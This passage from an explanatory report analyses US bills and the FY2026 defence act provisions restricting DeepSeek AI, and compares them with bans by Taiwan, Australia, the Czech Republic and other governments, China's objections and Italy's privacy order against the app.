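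The House referred the bill, H.R. 1121, to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. It was still there in late July 2026, nearly 18 months later, according to a record of congressional activity on the bill, and there has been no known vote on it since. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Hawley's proposal to cut AI ties with China

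Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced a much broader bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) would have prohibited companies, universities and individuals from importing AI technology developed in China, exporting American AI technology to China, doing AI research with Chinese institutions or investing in Chinese AI companies. Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States.

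Critics focused on the import ban because downloading an open-weight model such as R1 from a public website could count as importing Chinese AI technology. The bill relied on export-control penalties, which run to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Its wording made it reasonable to worry that students could be imprisoned for downloading a model, though Hawley may not have intended that.

The import ban could also have made it harder to check whether DeepSeek's models were dangerous. For example, CrowdStrike tested the code R1 wrote using downloaded weights, and private researchers could not have repeated the test without importing them. The export ban raised a similar problem for American universities, since a model they publish for anyone to download is also available in China.

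Hawley's bill addressed the growth of an American market for Chinese models, which a device ban does not. But it would have heavily burdened people who never send anything to DeepSeek, and Congress did not enact it.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

On 25 June 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill that would have covered AI from several countries without naming any company. According to The Washington Times (2025), Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, supported it in the Senate. The *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have required the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), the interagency body that recommends supplier bans, to list AI that "a foreign adversary" produces or develops. MeriTalk identifies the foreign adversaries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

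Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI* describes a timetable in which the council would have 60 days to draw up its list. Agency heads would have to act within 90 days, but OMB would have 180 days to publish the list, so agencies might have to make decisions about products before suppliers knew their products were listed. The council would then update the list at least every 180 days. An owner could get a product removed by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, if the council reviewed the claim and agreed.

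Accounts differ on what agencies would have to do about a listed product. MeriTalk reported that agencies could not use it without approval from Congress and OMB, and Moolenaar has described the bill as a ban. But according to *No Adversarial AI Act*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup, agencies would have to review such AI and consider excluding or removing it. If that is right, an agency head could review a listed Chinese model, decide the risk was acceptable and keep it. The sponsors also promised narrow exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

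Moolenaar argued that "U.S. government systems cannot be powered by tools built to serve authoritarian interests". MeriTalk also quotes him as saying that the United States was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. A stronger argument for a list is that the risks that justify a rule against DeepSeek are often not specific to DeepSeek. Chinese propaganda, for example, appeared about as often in a rival Kimi model, and a law that names one company encourages agencies to switch to its nearest competitor.

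A list would be harder to maintain for open-weight models than for apps. The council would have to decide how much a model must be altered to count as a different product. If it listed only the originals, an agency could use a renamed copy. Trying to list every variant would mean tracking thousands of them and including many that American researchers had made for harmless purposes.

Krishnamoorthi tried to attach the proposal to the House's defence bill in late August 2025. His amendment, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, has the same list and 60-day and 180-day deadlines, but it did not become law. The original bill was still in committee in June 2026, and no other bill had replaced it by 19 October, when Moolenaar welcomed the DHS order. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he still said that the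 No Adversarial AI Act, "if passed", would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries.

### How DeepSeek entered the defence act

Few AI bills become law on their own. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted by February 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. But Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so members try to attach measures to it that might otherwise never get a vote.

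The House and Senate passed separate defence bills in September and October 2025, and negotiators then agreed on a common text. The House approved it by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December, and the Senate by 77 to 20 a week later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Trump signed it on 18 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). These votes are weak evidence of opinion on DeepSeek, because only about two of the act's more than 3,000 pages concern it.

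### Section 1532: the Defense Department and its contractors

Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the "exclusion and removal" of covered AI from the department's systems and devices. The requirement applies to all of the department's systems, including those used for payroll and weapons. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the section in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

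"Covered artificial intelligence" means any AI that DeepSeek developed, including successors, along with AI from High-Flyer and companies tied to it. The definition applies wherever the AI runs, so it covers R1 on DeepSeek's servers in China, on an American cloud service and on a laptop with no internet connection. This was the main practical change, because the Pentagon's January 2025 block had cut off DeepSeek's website but not copies of its models on approved platforms such as Ask Sage. Since January 2026, Pentagon staff have needed a waiver to use those copies.

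Section 1532 is harder to apply to models that combine several developers' work. DeepSeek has published small models that it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The ban covers these because DeepSeek developed them, even though some of the weights came from an American model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that China censors and published the result as R1 1776. Section 1532 has no rule for a model like this, where DeepSeek did most of the work but Perplexity developed the finished version, so a cautious contractor would avoid it. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, warns that the word "successor" also raises complicated questions about how far the ban extends.

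#### What contractors may not do

Contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers, for example, cannot use R1 to write software for a military jet, but its airliner division can still use R1 for commercial work. Congress was stricter with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in the 2019 defence act, which stopped agencies from contracting with companies that relied on Huawei's equipment, even for work outside the contract.

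The limit may matter less in practice. A large company often gives all its employees the same software, and it would be in breach as soon as someone used an email assistant built on DeepSeek for a defence contract. Dropping the assistant would be simpler than keeping it away from the defence staff. Freshfields also expects the Pentagon to make suppliers, including subcontractors, certify that they comply. A false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment.

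#### The 20 percent test

A company's AI is covered if High-Flyer owns, funds or supports the company, or if High-Flyer "directly or indirectly owns at least a 20 percent stake" in it. No minimum applies to funding or support, so if High-Flyer put money into a start-up in return for 5 percent of its shares, the start-up's AI would be covered. The 20 percent test therefore matters mainly when High-Flyer buys shares from another investor, because the company then receives no money.

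If High-Flyer owned half of a holding company that owned 40 percent of an AI developer, multiplying the two shares would give High-Flyer an indirect stake of exactly 20 percent, which meets the threshold. But Section 1532 doesn't specify whether to multiply them, or how a contractor should find out who owns a private Chinese company.

The sentence can also be read in two ways. The more natural reading is that a company is covered if High-Flyer owns a fifth of it, but the words could mean that a company is covered if one of those part-owned companies funds or supports it. Suppose High-Flyer owned a quarter of a chip company, and the chip company gave a grant to a university laboratory. The laboratory's models would be covered only on the wider reading. Congress probably did not intend the wider reading, but a supplier who has to sign a certificate may want the Pentagon to confirm that the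 narrower one applies.

#### The four grounds for a waiver

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case if a waiver is necessary for any of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities that support national security
- mission-critical functions

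These grounds allow much more research than the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which had an exception only for security research. A military laboratory could apply to use R1 in a study of translation or medicine, but a university team working on a defence contract might find it quicker to use an American open-weight model than to wait for the Secretary's decision.

Mission-critical functions are the broadest of the four grounds for a waiver, since most military offices can describe some of their work that way. The Secretary must take the steps the Secretary thinks necessary to reduce a waiver's risks, but section 1532 sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about them. The same act is stricter about Chinese biotechnology suppliers. An intelligence agency that waives the ban on contracts with them must notify Congress within 30 days and explain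 why.

### Other Chinese AI companies

The ban on DeepSeek and High-Flyer is mandatory, but Congress let the Secretary decide whether to restrict other AI companies in a separate category. Section 1532 defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" to include any AI company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that is under those countries' ownership, control or influence without adequate safeguards. The category also includes AI companies on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. For these companies, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance within 30 days, and only about AI the Secretary had determined to be a risk to national security. If the Secretary issues such guidance about a company's AI, contractors must stop using it.

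Alibaba is a covered company because it is based in China, but section 1532 does not by itself forbid a contractor to use Alibaba's Qwen to summarise documents for the Pentagon. The Secretary would first have to decide that Qwen was a risk and then issue guidance against it. The contractor would, however, need a waiver to use DeepSeek's R1 for the same documents.

Several professional summaries miss this difference, probably because the terms "covered artificial intelligence" and "covered artificial intelligence company" are so similar. The law firm Freshfields puts DeepSeek and all companies based in the four countries under a single definition of "Covered AI". Another law firm's guide, WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, says that neither the Pentagon nor contractors may use AI systems "domiciled in covered nations". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and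 Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) makes much the same mistake. Both this report and WilmerHale's guide also omit mission-critical functions from the grounds for a waiver.

A company that relied on these summaries would not risk prosecution, but it might give up models it was allowed to use. The error also makes Congress look more decisive than it was. Congress had a proposal for a government-wide list of Chinese AI, but even for the military it banned only one corporate group and left decisions about the others to the Secretary.

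### Section 6604: the intelligence agencies

Section 6604 is narrower than its heading, "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems". U.S. Congress (2025) gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to develop standards that require the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their national security systems. The standards also apply to systems that contractors and others run on the agencies' behalf.

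The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a purchasing memo issued under the Defense Department's secondary name, contains the legal definition of a national security system. The definition includes systems used for intelligence work, cryptography, weapons and the command of troops, and systems that hold classified information. A system critical to a military or intelligence mission also qualifies, unless it handles routine business such as payroll or personnel records. An intelligence agency's unclassified payroll computer is therefore probably outside section 6604.

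The ban covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". This is narrower than section 1532 because it leaves out other AI that DeepSeek developed and does not mention High-Flyer. It is doubtful whether a copy of R1 on a classified server counts as "the DeepSeek application". In the preceding section, Congress used the word "models" when it set rules for publicly available AI that agencies host in classified environments. The difference in wording supports reading "application" as the app alone.

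Section 6604 also requires exceptions for research and for "national security purposes", with standards for reducing the risk. The second exception could be very broad, because nearly everything an agency does on a national security system has a national security purpose. The section's practical effect therefore depends mostly on how strictly the Director wrote the standards.

Section 1532 covers all systems of the intelligence agencies in the Defense Department, such as the National Security Agency, so the gaps matter more for the Central Intelligence Agency and the intelligence offices of civilian departments. At the State Department, for example, section 6604 covers the intelligence bureau's national security systems but not the computers that most diplomats use.

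### How the two sections were carried out

Little is publicly known about what the Pentagon and the Director did to meet their deadlines. Neither section requires them to publish their instructions or report to Congress, so they could have complied without outsiders knowing. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might want to oversee how the Defense Department was carrying out the act's AI provisions.

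The most relevant public document is the purchasing memo, which changed the Department of War's contracting rules on 29 June 2026. The date comes from *DFARS Class Deviation Implements Prohibition on Contracting with Lobbyists* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The department added a set of rules on "Prohibited Sources". The memo's covering letter lists two older laws as the reason for the change, both about contracts with Chinese military companies and their lobbyists. It does not mention section 1532, although the added rules would have been a natural place for the ban on DeepSeek.

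Those rules stop the department from signing a contract with a Chinese military company, whereas section 1532 stops an American contractor from using DeepSeek's AI on a defence job. A contractor can download R1 for free without signing a contract with DeepSeek or ever dealing with it.

Section 1532 applies to contractors directly, so the ban took effect in January 2026 whether or not the department had changed its standard contracts. But the ban is harder to enforce without a contract clause, because with one, suppliers know what to check and officials can hold them to a specific promise. A small subcontractor that doesn't keep up with defence legislation could easily use a DeepSeek-based tool without knowing that Congress had banned it.

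The Pentagon's attitude to AI in 2026 is mixed evidence of how thoroughly it would remove DeepSeek. Lawfare reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the department to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and had set up a board to remove anything that slowed its adoption of AI. It also described the security of AI systems as one area where the Pentagon and Congress agreed. Hegseth therefore probably had little reason to resist removing DeepSeek, particularly since the department had American models on GenAI.mil. It is less clear that the department would spend much effort searching contractors' computers for copies of DeepSeek's weights.

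### What remained open for civilian agencies

Before the DHS order, the only federal laws that named DeepSeek covered defence and intelligence. The bills that would have covered civilian agencies had not passed.

| Measure | Outcome | AI covered | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Not enacted | The DeepSeek application and its successors | All executive agencies |
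| Hawley's bill | Not enacted | AI technology developed in China | Companies, universities and individuals |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not enacted | Listed AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | All executive agencies |
| Section 1532 | Law since December 2025 | All AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer and companies tied to High-Flyer | The Defense Department, and contractors working for it |
| Section 6604 | Law since December 2025 | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Intelligence agencies, on national security systems |

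Congress has not published a reason for leaving the civilian agencies out. The simplest explanation is that the armed services committees mainly write defence acts, while H.R. 1121 belonged to the Oversight Committee. Many civilian agencies had also blocked the app by then, which made the matter less urgent. But those blocks did little about hosted weights or software from vendors, both of which section 1532 covered for the military. In the first half of 2026, a software company could still sell the Agriculture Department a tool built on R1 if the department's own checks allowed it, but a defence contractor broke federal law by using the same tool on a Pentagon project.

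## Which foreign governments barred DeepSeek from official use?

By the end of 2025, at least eight governments outside the United States had told some or all of their staff to keep DeepSeek off their work devices. Taiwan, Australia, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Belgium each had a single rule covering most of the national administration. American civilian agencies had no such rule until the DHS order of July 2026. South Korean ministries acted one by one, Canada's government mostly gave advice, and India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools in general. These measures applied to official work and equipment, whereas privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the public app.

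| Date | Government | Instrument | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | India | Finance ministry letter | All AI tools on the ministry's office devices | Instruction to staff |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | Digital ministry notice under 2019 cabinet rules | Public bodies, state companies and critical infrastructure | Binding |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Direction under the protective security framework | Systems and devices of federal departments and most agencies | Binding |
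| By 6 February 2025 | South Korea | Separate restrictions by at least five ministries | Each ministry's own staff | Binding within each ministry |
| 6 February 2025 | Canada | Memo from the chief information officer | Government devices | Advice, except on phones already restricted |
| February 2025 | Netherlands | Ban by the junior minister for digitalisation | Civil servants in all ministries | Binding |
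| 9 July 2025 | Czech Republic | Cyber agency's warning | Devices that connect to important computer systems | Duty to treat the risk as high |
| 9 July 2025 | Czech Republic | Government resolution | State-owned devices | Binding within 30 days |
| 11 September 2025 | Belgium | Minister's circular | Federal government services | Binding from 1 December |

### Taiwan

Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official use eleven days after R1's release, under rules that its cabinet, the Executive Yuan, had announced in 2019. These rules, the Principles on Restricting the Use of Products That Endanger National Cyber Security, require public bodies to restrict all such products, so the Ministry of Digital Affairs only had to decide that DeepSeek was one.

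Taiwan's restriction on government use of DeepSeek is best understood as binding. Despite its title, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* describes a warning "advising" agencies to restrict DeepSeek, but the ministry also explains that the 2019 principles make such restrictions mandatory. Taipei Times reported that the ministry's 31 January statement told government departments they were not allowed to use the service.

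The rule covers central and local agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and public venues, including those run by contractors. It applies indirectly to critical infrastructure and government-funded foundations, because the authorities that supervise each industry must make sure these organisations comply.

The ministry justified the ban by saying that DeepSeek is a Chinese product that sends data across borders and could leak it. But Taiwan's government already forbade officials to give any generative AI system confidential information, personal data or anything else it had not cleared for publication. For officials who obeyed that rule, the ban mainly ended harmless uses, such as translating a published press release. It offered more protection against officials who were careless about what they typed.

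The ministry announced no deadline or exceptions, and Taipei Times (2025) reported that it gave no further details about enforcement. The day after the announcement, opposition legislator Lee Yen-hsiu complained that the ministry had not explained the ban properly and that such broad restrictions could harm academic research and students' learning. Some governing-party legislators supported the ban because Taiwan is vulnerable to military and cyber threats. Lee had a good point about research, because the ministry's reason doesn't apply to a copy of R1 on a public university's own computer. The ministry's notice did not say whether a researcher could keep such a copy.

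### Australia

Australia's federal bodies must follow a common set of security rules, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). Under it, the most senior civil servant in the Department of Home Affairs can issue a direction about a particular risk after considering advice from the government's technical agencies. The head of each body must then obey it, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. Stephanie Foster, who held the post, issued a direction on DeepSeek on 4 February 2025. The department's announcement, *PSPF Direction Update* (2025), calls it "mandatory".

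Foster required agencies to prevent anyone from opening, using or installing DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" on government systems and devices, and to remove any copies they found. The department's summary gives no deadline.

Australia's direction applied to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which iTnews describes as nearly all federal departments and agencies. The category excludes the national broadcaster, the postal service and the company that runs the national broadband network. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, politicians and their staff also had to comply, but everyone could still use DeepSeek on private devices.

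Foster's reasons were that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data and that a foreign government could demand that data through "extrajudicial directions" that conflict with Australian law. The week before, CyberCX, an Australian security company, had recommended at least a temporary restriction. It made a stronger claim than Foster did, that the Chinese government "almost certain[ly]" directed and controlled DeepSeek, including its models.

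Australia's exceptions to its DeepSeek ban were narrower than those for TikTok. Under the country's 2023 direction on TikTok, an agency's chief security officer could approve using the app for any "legitimate business reason" if the agency managed the risk. A health department could perhaps have used this exception to run a TikTok campaign for teenagers. For DeepSeek, only agencies with national security or regulatory work, including law enforcement, could ask for an exemption.

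#### How the Australian states adapted the rule

New South Wales blocked the app a few days before the federal government did. Other states then wrote their own versions of the federal direction. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) directed Western Australia's agencies to act as soon as practicable and report on compliance by 19 February. It added that the state's position on DeepSeek did not extend to other AI products.

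The South Australian Government (2025) also required its agencies, from 5 February, to tell employees not to use DeepSeek for any government work or enter any government information into it. The ruling did not otherwise restrict private phones, but agencies that let staff read official data on them had to assess the risk of having DeepSeek on the same device.

Victoria's rule is less strict in form. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* requires a public body that wants to depart from the rule to give its reasons in writing to the head of the state premier's department. It limits exemptions to law enforcement and regulatory work. Anyone permitted to use DeepSeek must use a separate device with no access to official information, store it away from sensitive conversations, and sign in with a shared or specially approved email address.

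South Australia and Victoria both exempt open models that an agency runs on a government system with suitable precautions, provided that "the entire codebase is available for inspection". Officials could therefore use R1 on a government server, though they could not open DeepSeek's website. However, the codebase condition suits ordinary software better than AI, and a strict reading might exclude R1 because DeepSeek has not published all the data and code it used to train its models. The two states presumably meant to allow models like R1.

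In October 2025 Foster replaced this product-by-product approach with one closer to Taiwan's. Federal bodies had until the end of that month to remove every product on a central Deny List, and they must also deal with any product the government adds later. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reported the change but did not name the products on the list.

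### The Czech Republic

The Czech government acted five months after Australia and published a much longer explanation. The National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) issued a warning, and a government resolution imposed the ban.

NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, issues warnings under section 12(1) of the Cyber Security Act when it learns of a threat. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July and published the next day, applies to devices that connect to critical infrastructure, essential services and other important information systems. The organisations responsible for those systems must record the threat from DeepSeek as "High", meaning likely to very likely, and take adequate measures against it. They can choose the measures, such as blocking DeepSeek completely or allowing it only on a few computers with no connection to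 anything important, but they cannot decide that the risk is negligible.

The warning also affects purchasing. Czech law requires many of these organisations to consider their security duties when choosing suppliers and to write the resulting requirements into contracts. NÚKIB noted that this does not unlawfully restrict competition, as long as it goes no further than the law requires. An operator that rejected a DeepSeek-based product could cite that position if the vendor complained.

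The Czech government approved its resolution on 9 July. According to NÚKIB (2025), it forbids ministries and the bodies under them to use DeepSeek's products in their work, on any state-owned device. They had 30 days to comply, the limit set by the government's rules of procedure. Prime Minister Petr Fiala said the government acted because of NÚKIB's warning, according to KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

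#### What the Czech rules allow

Both instruments exempt DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot communicate with servers that DeepSeek or its related companies use. The source code must also be public, which raises the same difficulty as in Australia, but the server condition is clear and an ordinary technician can check it. The warning also exempts security testing, research and analysis.

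This test also helps with other vendors' software, since both instruments cover DeepSeek's programming interface. A Czech ministry could not use a translation tool that sends text to DeepSeek through that interface, but it could use one that runs R1 on the ministry's own computers with no connection to DeepSeek. NÚKIB expected Western companies to build DeepSeek into their products, especially if DeepSeek sold its services below cost, and warned that users may not realise when another company's application relies on the interface.

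#### How good were NÚKIB's reasons?

NÚKIB's case was strongest on the app. It had analysed the Android version and found weak protection against attackers who intercept a user's connection, for example on public wireless networks. It also had reason to distrust the Chinese state, because Czech intelligence and security agencies had concluded that APT31, a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, had been attacking an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022.

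One of NÚKIB's legal arguments had played little part in the American debate. Under Chinese rules from 2021, technology companies must report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days and may not tell foreign organisations about them. NÚKIB wrote that the industry ministry passes these reports to the Ministry of State Security. If DeepSeek found a serious flaw in its app, Chinese spies could learn of it before foreign users did.

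Other parts of the warning are weaker. NÚKIB treated DeepSeek's offices in a government-supported technology district as a sign of close ties to the state, although many private companies have offices in such districts. It also wrote that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had "probably" worked on technology with military uses through a university professor. Even if he had, that would be little evidence of what happens to Czech officials' data.

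NÚKIB also said that "available information" indicated that data was going to China Mobile and Huawei, and that its internal analysis supported this. This went further than the findings of the researchers who had found code linked to China Mobile on DeepSeek's website but had not seen it send data. NÚKIB may have had better evidence than the researchers, since it also used classified information from Czech and foreign partners, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

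The agency also discussed censorship and propaganda, but explicitly separated them from its reasons for the warning. That was consistent with the exemption for local models, which still have much of their political bias.

NÚKIB also recommended that people in senior political and public positions avoid DeepSeek altogether, not only on work devices, since a foreign intelligence service could use personal details for blackmail. It asked the general public only to think carefully about what they type.

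### Bans, blocks and advice elsewhere

In March 2023, the Dutch government had already advised civil servants against having apps from companies in countries with offensive cyber programmes on their work phones. A later letter to parliament describes the second step, in which staff would be allowed to use only apps the government had approved in advance. That would keep DeepSeek's app off work phones but would not stop anyone from opening its website on an office computer, so a ban naming DeepSeek still had a purpose.

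In February 2025, Zsolt Szabó, the Dutch junior minister for digitalisation, announced a ban on civil servants using DeepSeek. He called the app "open to spying", according to Dutch News' *DeepSeek banned from civil servants’ computers over spy concerns* (2025). Computable reported that the ban applies to all ministries and covers civil servants' activities at work.

South Korea's ministries of trade, foreign affairs and defence restricted DeepSeek first, and its environment and gender equality ministries had done the same by 6 February. The environment ministry registered DeepSeek as a harmful website and blocked it because the ministry handles sensitive information about national infrastructure, according to a report translated by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The education ministry took the milder step of sending universities an advisory.

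Canada's federal government did not impose a general ban on DeepSeek. On 6 February, its chief information officer, Dominic Rochon, recommended that departments restrict the chatbot on government devices, CKOM reported. The only restriction already in force covered mobile devices that Shared Services Canada, the government's common technology provider, manages for many departments. Global News described this as a ban on "some" government devices.

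The wording matters because Canada had issued a binding order against TikTok two years earlier. In the Government of Canada's *Direction on TikTok* (2023), the chief information officer cited a specific power under government policy and used the words "I am directing" to order departments to block the app from 5 pm on 27 February. Rochon could probably have used the same power against DeepSeek. British Columbia's provincial government went further and barred its public-sector staff from using DeepSeek. The Tyee (2025) reported that the province's chief information officer judged the risk "too high".

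India's measure was the earliest of these and the least specific to China. On 29 January, the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure told staff to strictly avoid AI tools "such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek etc" on office devices because they endangered the confidentiality of government data, according to Rediff (2025). People Matters' *ChatGPT, DeepSeek banned as Finance Ministry tightens AI security policies* reported that the letter went to five departments of the ministry shortly before the national budget, when leaks would have been especially embarrassing. DeepSeek's sudden fame may explain why the ministry named it, but the rule applied equally to ChatGPT, an American company's chatbot. The rule did not bind other Indian ministries.

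Belgium took the longest to impose a ban. Its federal parliament had already blocked the chatbot on its own systems, according to Belga's *Belgian parliament blocks Chinese AI model DeepSeek*. In June 2025, federal services had to list all the AI tools they used. Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system* records that Vanessa Matz, the minister, adopted a circular against DeepSeek on 11 September. Staff had until 1 December to remove it from their work devices. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek use halted across Belgian federal workplaces* reports that the decision followed an assessment by the national cybersecurity centre, and that Matz called the ban preventive. Listing the tools first was sensible because it shows officials where they need to remove the product, but it also left federal staff free to use DeepSeek for more than ten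 months after R1's release, unless their own employer had blocked it.

### China's objections

At a press conference on 6 February 2025, a reporter from South Korea's Yonhap News Agency asked the Chinese foreign ministry about restrictions on DeepSeek in South Korea, Italy, Australia, India, the United States and Japan. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China opposed "moves to overstretch the concept of national security or politicize trade and tech issues", and would firmly protect the rights of Chinese companies. He did not threaten retaliation or address any particular government's reasons, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025* (2025). Four days later, Guo repeated the objection and added that China opposed drawing ideological lines, CGTN reported in *China stands ready to enhance exchange and cooperation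 on AI* (2025).

Li Baiyang of Nanjing University told the state-owned Global Times that Western governments presumed foreign AI companies guilty. Li also thought that American technology companies understood DeepSeek better than American agencies did, since Microsoft and Nvidia had begun to offer R1 within days of its release. The newspaper's *DeepSeek's wide adoption a market-driven choice* (2025) presents the companies' adoption of R1 as contradicting the government restrictions, but hosting R1 outside China avoids the data transfers that most of the governments feared.

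The charge that these bans overstretch national security is weak against a rule for a government's own computers, because any employer may choose which software its staff use. It is more reasonable against Taiwan's ban, which extended to schools and gave Chinese origin as a reason in itself. It is weakest against the Czech and Australian state rules, because they allow DeepSeek's models when the data isn't sent abroad.

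### Did governments copy one another?

The first governments to act probably did so independently. India's finance ministry, Taiwan and New South Wales all acted between 29 January and the first days of February, which left little time for imitation, and they used different instruments. The sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app prompted all of them to act. No joint statement or agreement to ban DeepSeek has become public, and South Korea's ministries acted separately, which would have been unlikely if governments had coordinated their bans.

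Later measures show clear signs of copying. Victoria and Western Australia openly based theirs on Australia's federal direction, and Belgium's circular refers to similar restrictions elsewhere. Montana's attorney general cited press reports about the bans in Australia, South Korea and Taiwan when banning DeepSeek in the state's Department of Justice (Knudsen, 2025).

The wording of the Czech rules suggests a further link, to Australian state rules. NÚKIB's rules covered "products, applications, solutions, websites and web services" from DeepSeek or any predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary or affiliated company. South Australia and Victoria had used almost the same list months earlier, with a similar exemption for local open-source models. Such a close match is unlikely to be chance. Czech officials may have borrowed the Australian text, or both may have adapted older wording for supplier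 bans.

Foreign partners also gave NÚKIB classified and unclassified information, and NÚKIB used their analysis of the app. This cooperation between security agencies doesn't mean that the partners agreed on a ban or chose its date.

NÚKIB used other governments' decisions as evidence, so it matters whether they judged DeepSeek independently or copied one another. It listed ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025, including Denmark and Norway, whose measures it did not describe. Because these places are far apart and have different cultures, NÚKIB concluded that they were responding to an objective assessment of the risk. But the list includes India, whose finance ministry had also objected to ChatGPT, and Canada, whose federal government had mostly made a recommendation. It also counts "some US states" as one entry, and several of those states had relied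 on the same few press reports about DeepSeek. The list would be strong evidence if each government had tested the app, but most have published no tests of their own.

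## Why did privacy regulators act against the app for everyone?

Data protection authorities in Italy, South Korea and the German state of Berlin acted against the DeepSeek app because they concluded that the company was breaking privacy laws that protect everyone in their territory. Unlike a ministry that bans an app from its own phones, a data protection authority has to identify a breach of the law, and the company can normally end the case by fixing it. DeepSeek's privacy policy and the behaviour of its app gave the authorities enough evidence to act without having to show that Chinese officials had read anyone's chats.

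In the European Union, national and regional authorities enforce the relevant law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a foreign company has a European headquarters, the authority in the country where it is based usually leads. The Irish regulator leads on TikTok because the company's European headquarters is in Ireland, as the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) explained in a notice to TikTok users. DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so any authority whose residents used the app could act on its own.

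### Italy's order

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was the first to act. It had also moved early against American companies. It fined the facial-recognition company Clearview €20 million in 2022 and temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*.

On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis it was collected, and whether it was kept in China. The regulator also asked what data DeepSeek had used to train its models. If the company had gathered personal data from websites, it had to explain how it informed people who had never signed up. The Garante's *The Italian Data Protection Authority requests information from Deepseek* (2025) gives a deadline of 20 days.

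DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The regulator, the Garante, called this reply wholly insufficient in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

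The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside it. Under the law's preamble, a website doesn't count as such an offer merely because people in the EU can open it, so DeepSeek's argument had some basis. But DeepSeek also had an app in Italian app stores until that week. The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy.

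The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several breaches. DeepSeek had not answered the regulator's main questions or appointed a representative in the EU. Its privacy policy was incomplete, available only in English, and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. A willing company could have fixed most of these problems within weeks. The exception was storing data in China, which the Garante treated as a failure to keep it secure. The regulator noted that the privacy policy gave China as the storage location, which supports press reports that DeepSeek had disclosed this by the end of January.

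The Garante called its measure a "definitive limitation" but imposed it urgently, before finishing its investigation, and reserved the right to decide differently at the end. Violating the order could bring criminal penalties and a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The order was addressed only to DeepSeek's two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing. It did not require Italian internet providers to block the website, so it would work only if DeepSeek complied or Italy could punish a company with no European office.

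### What happened in Italy afterwards

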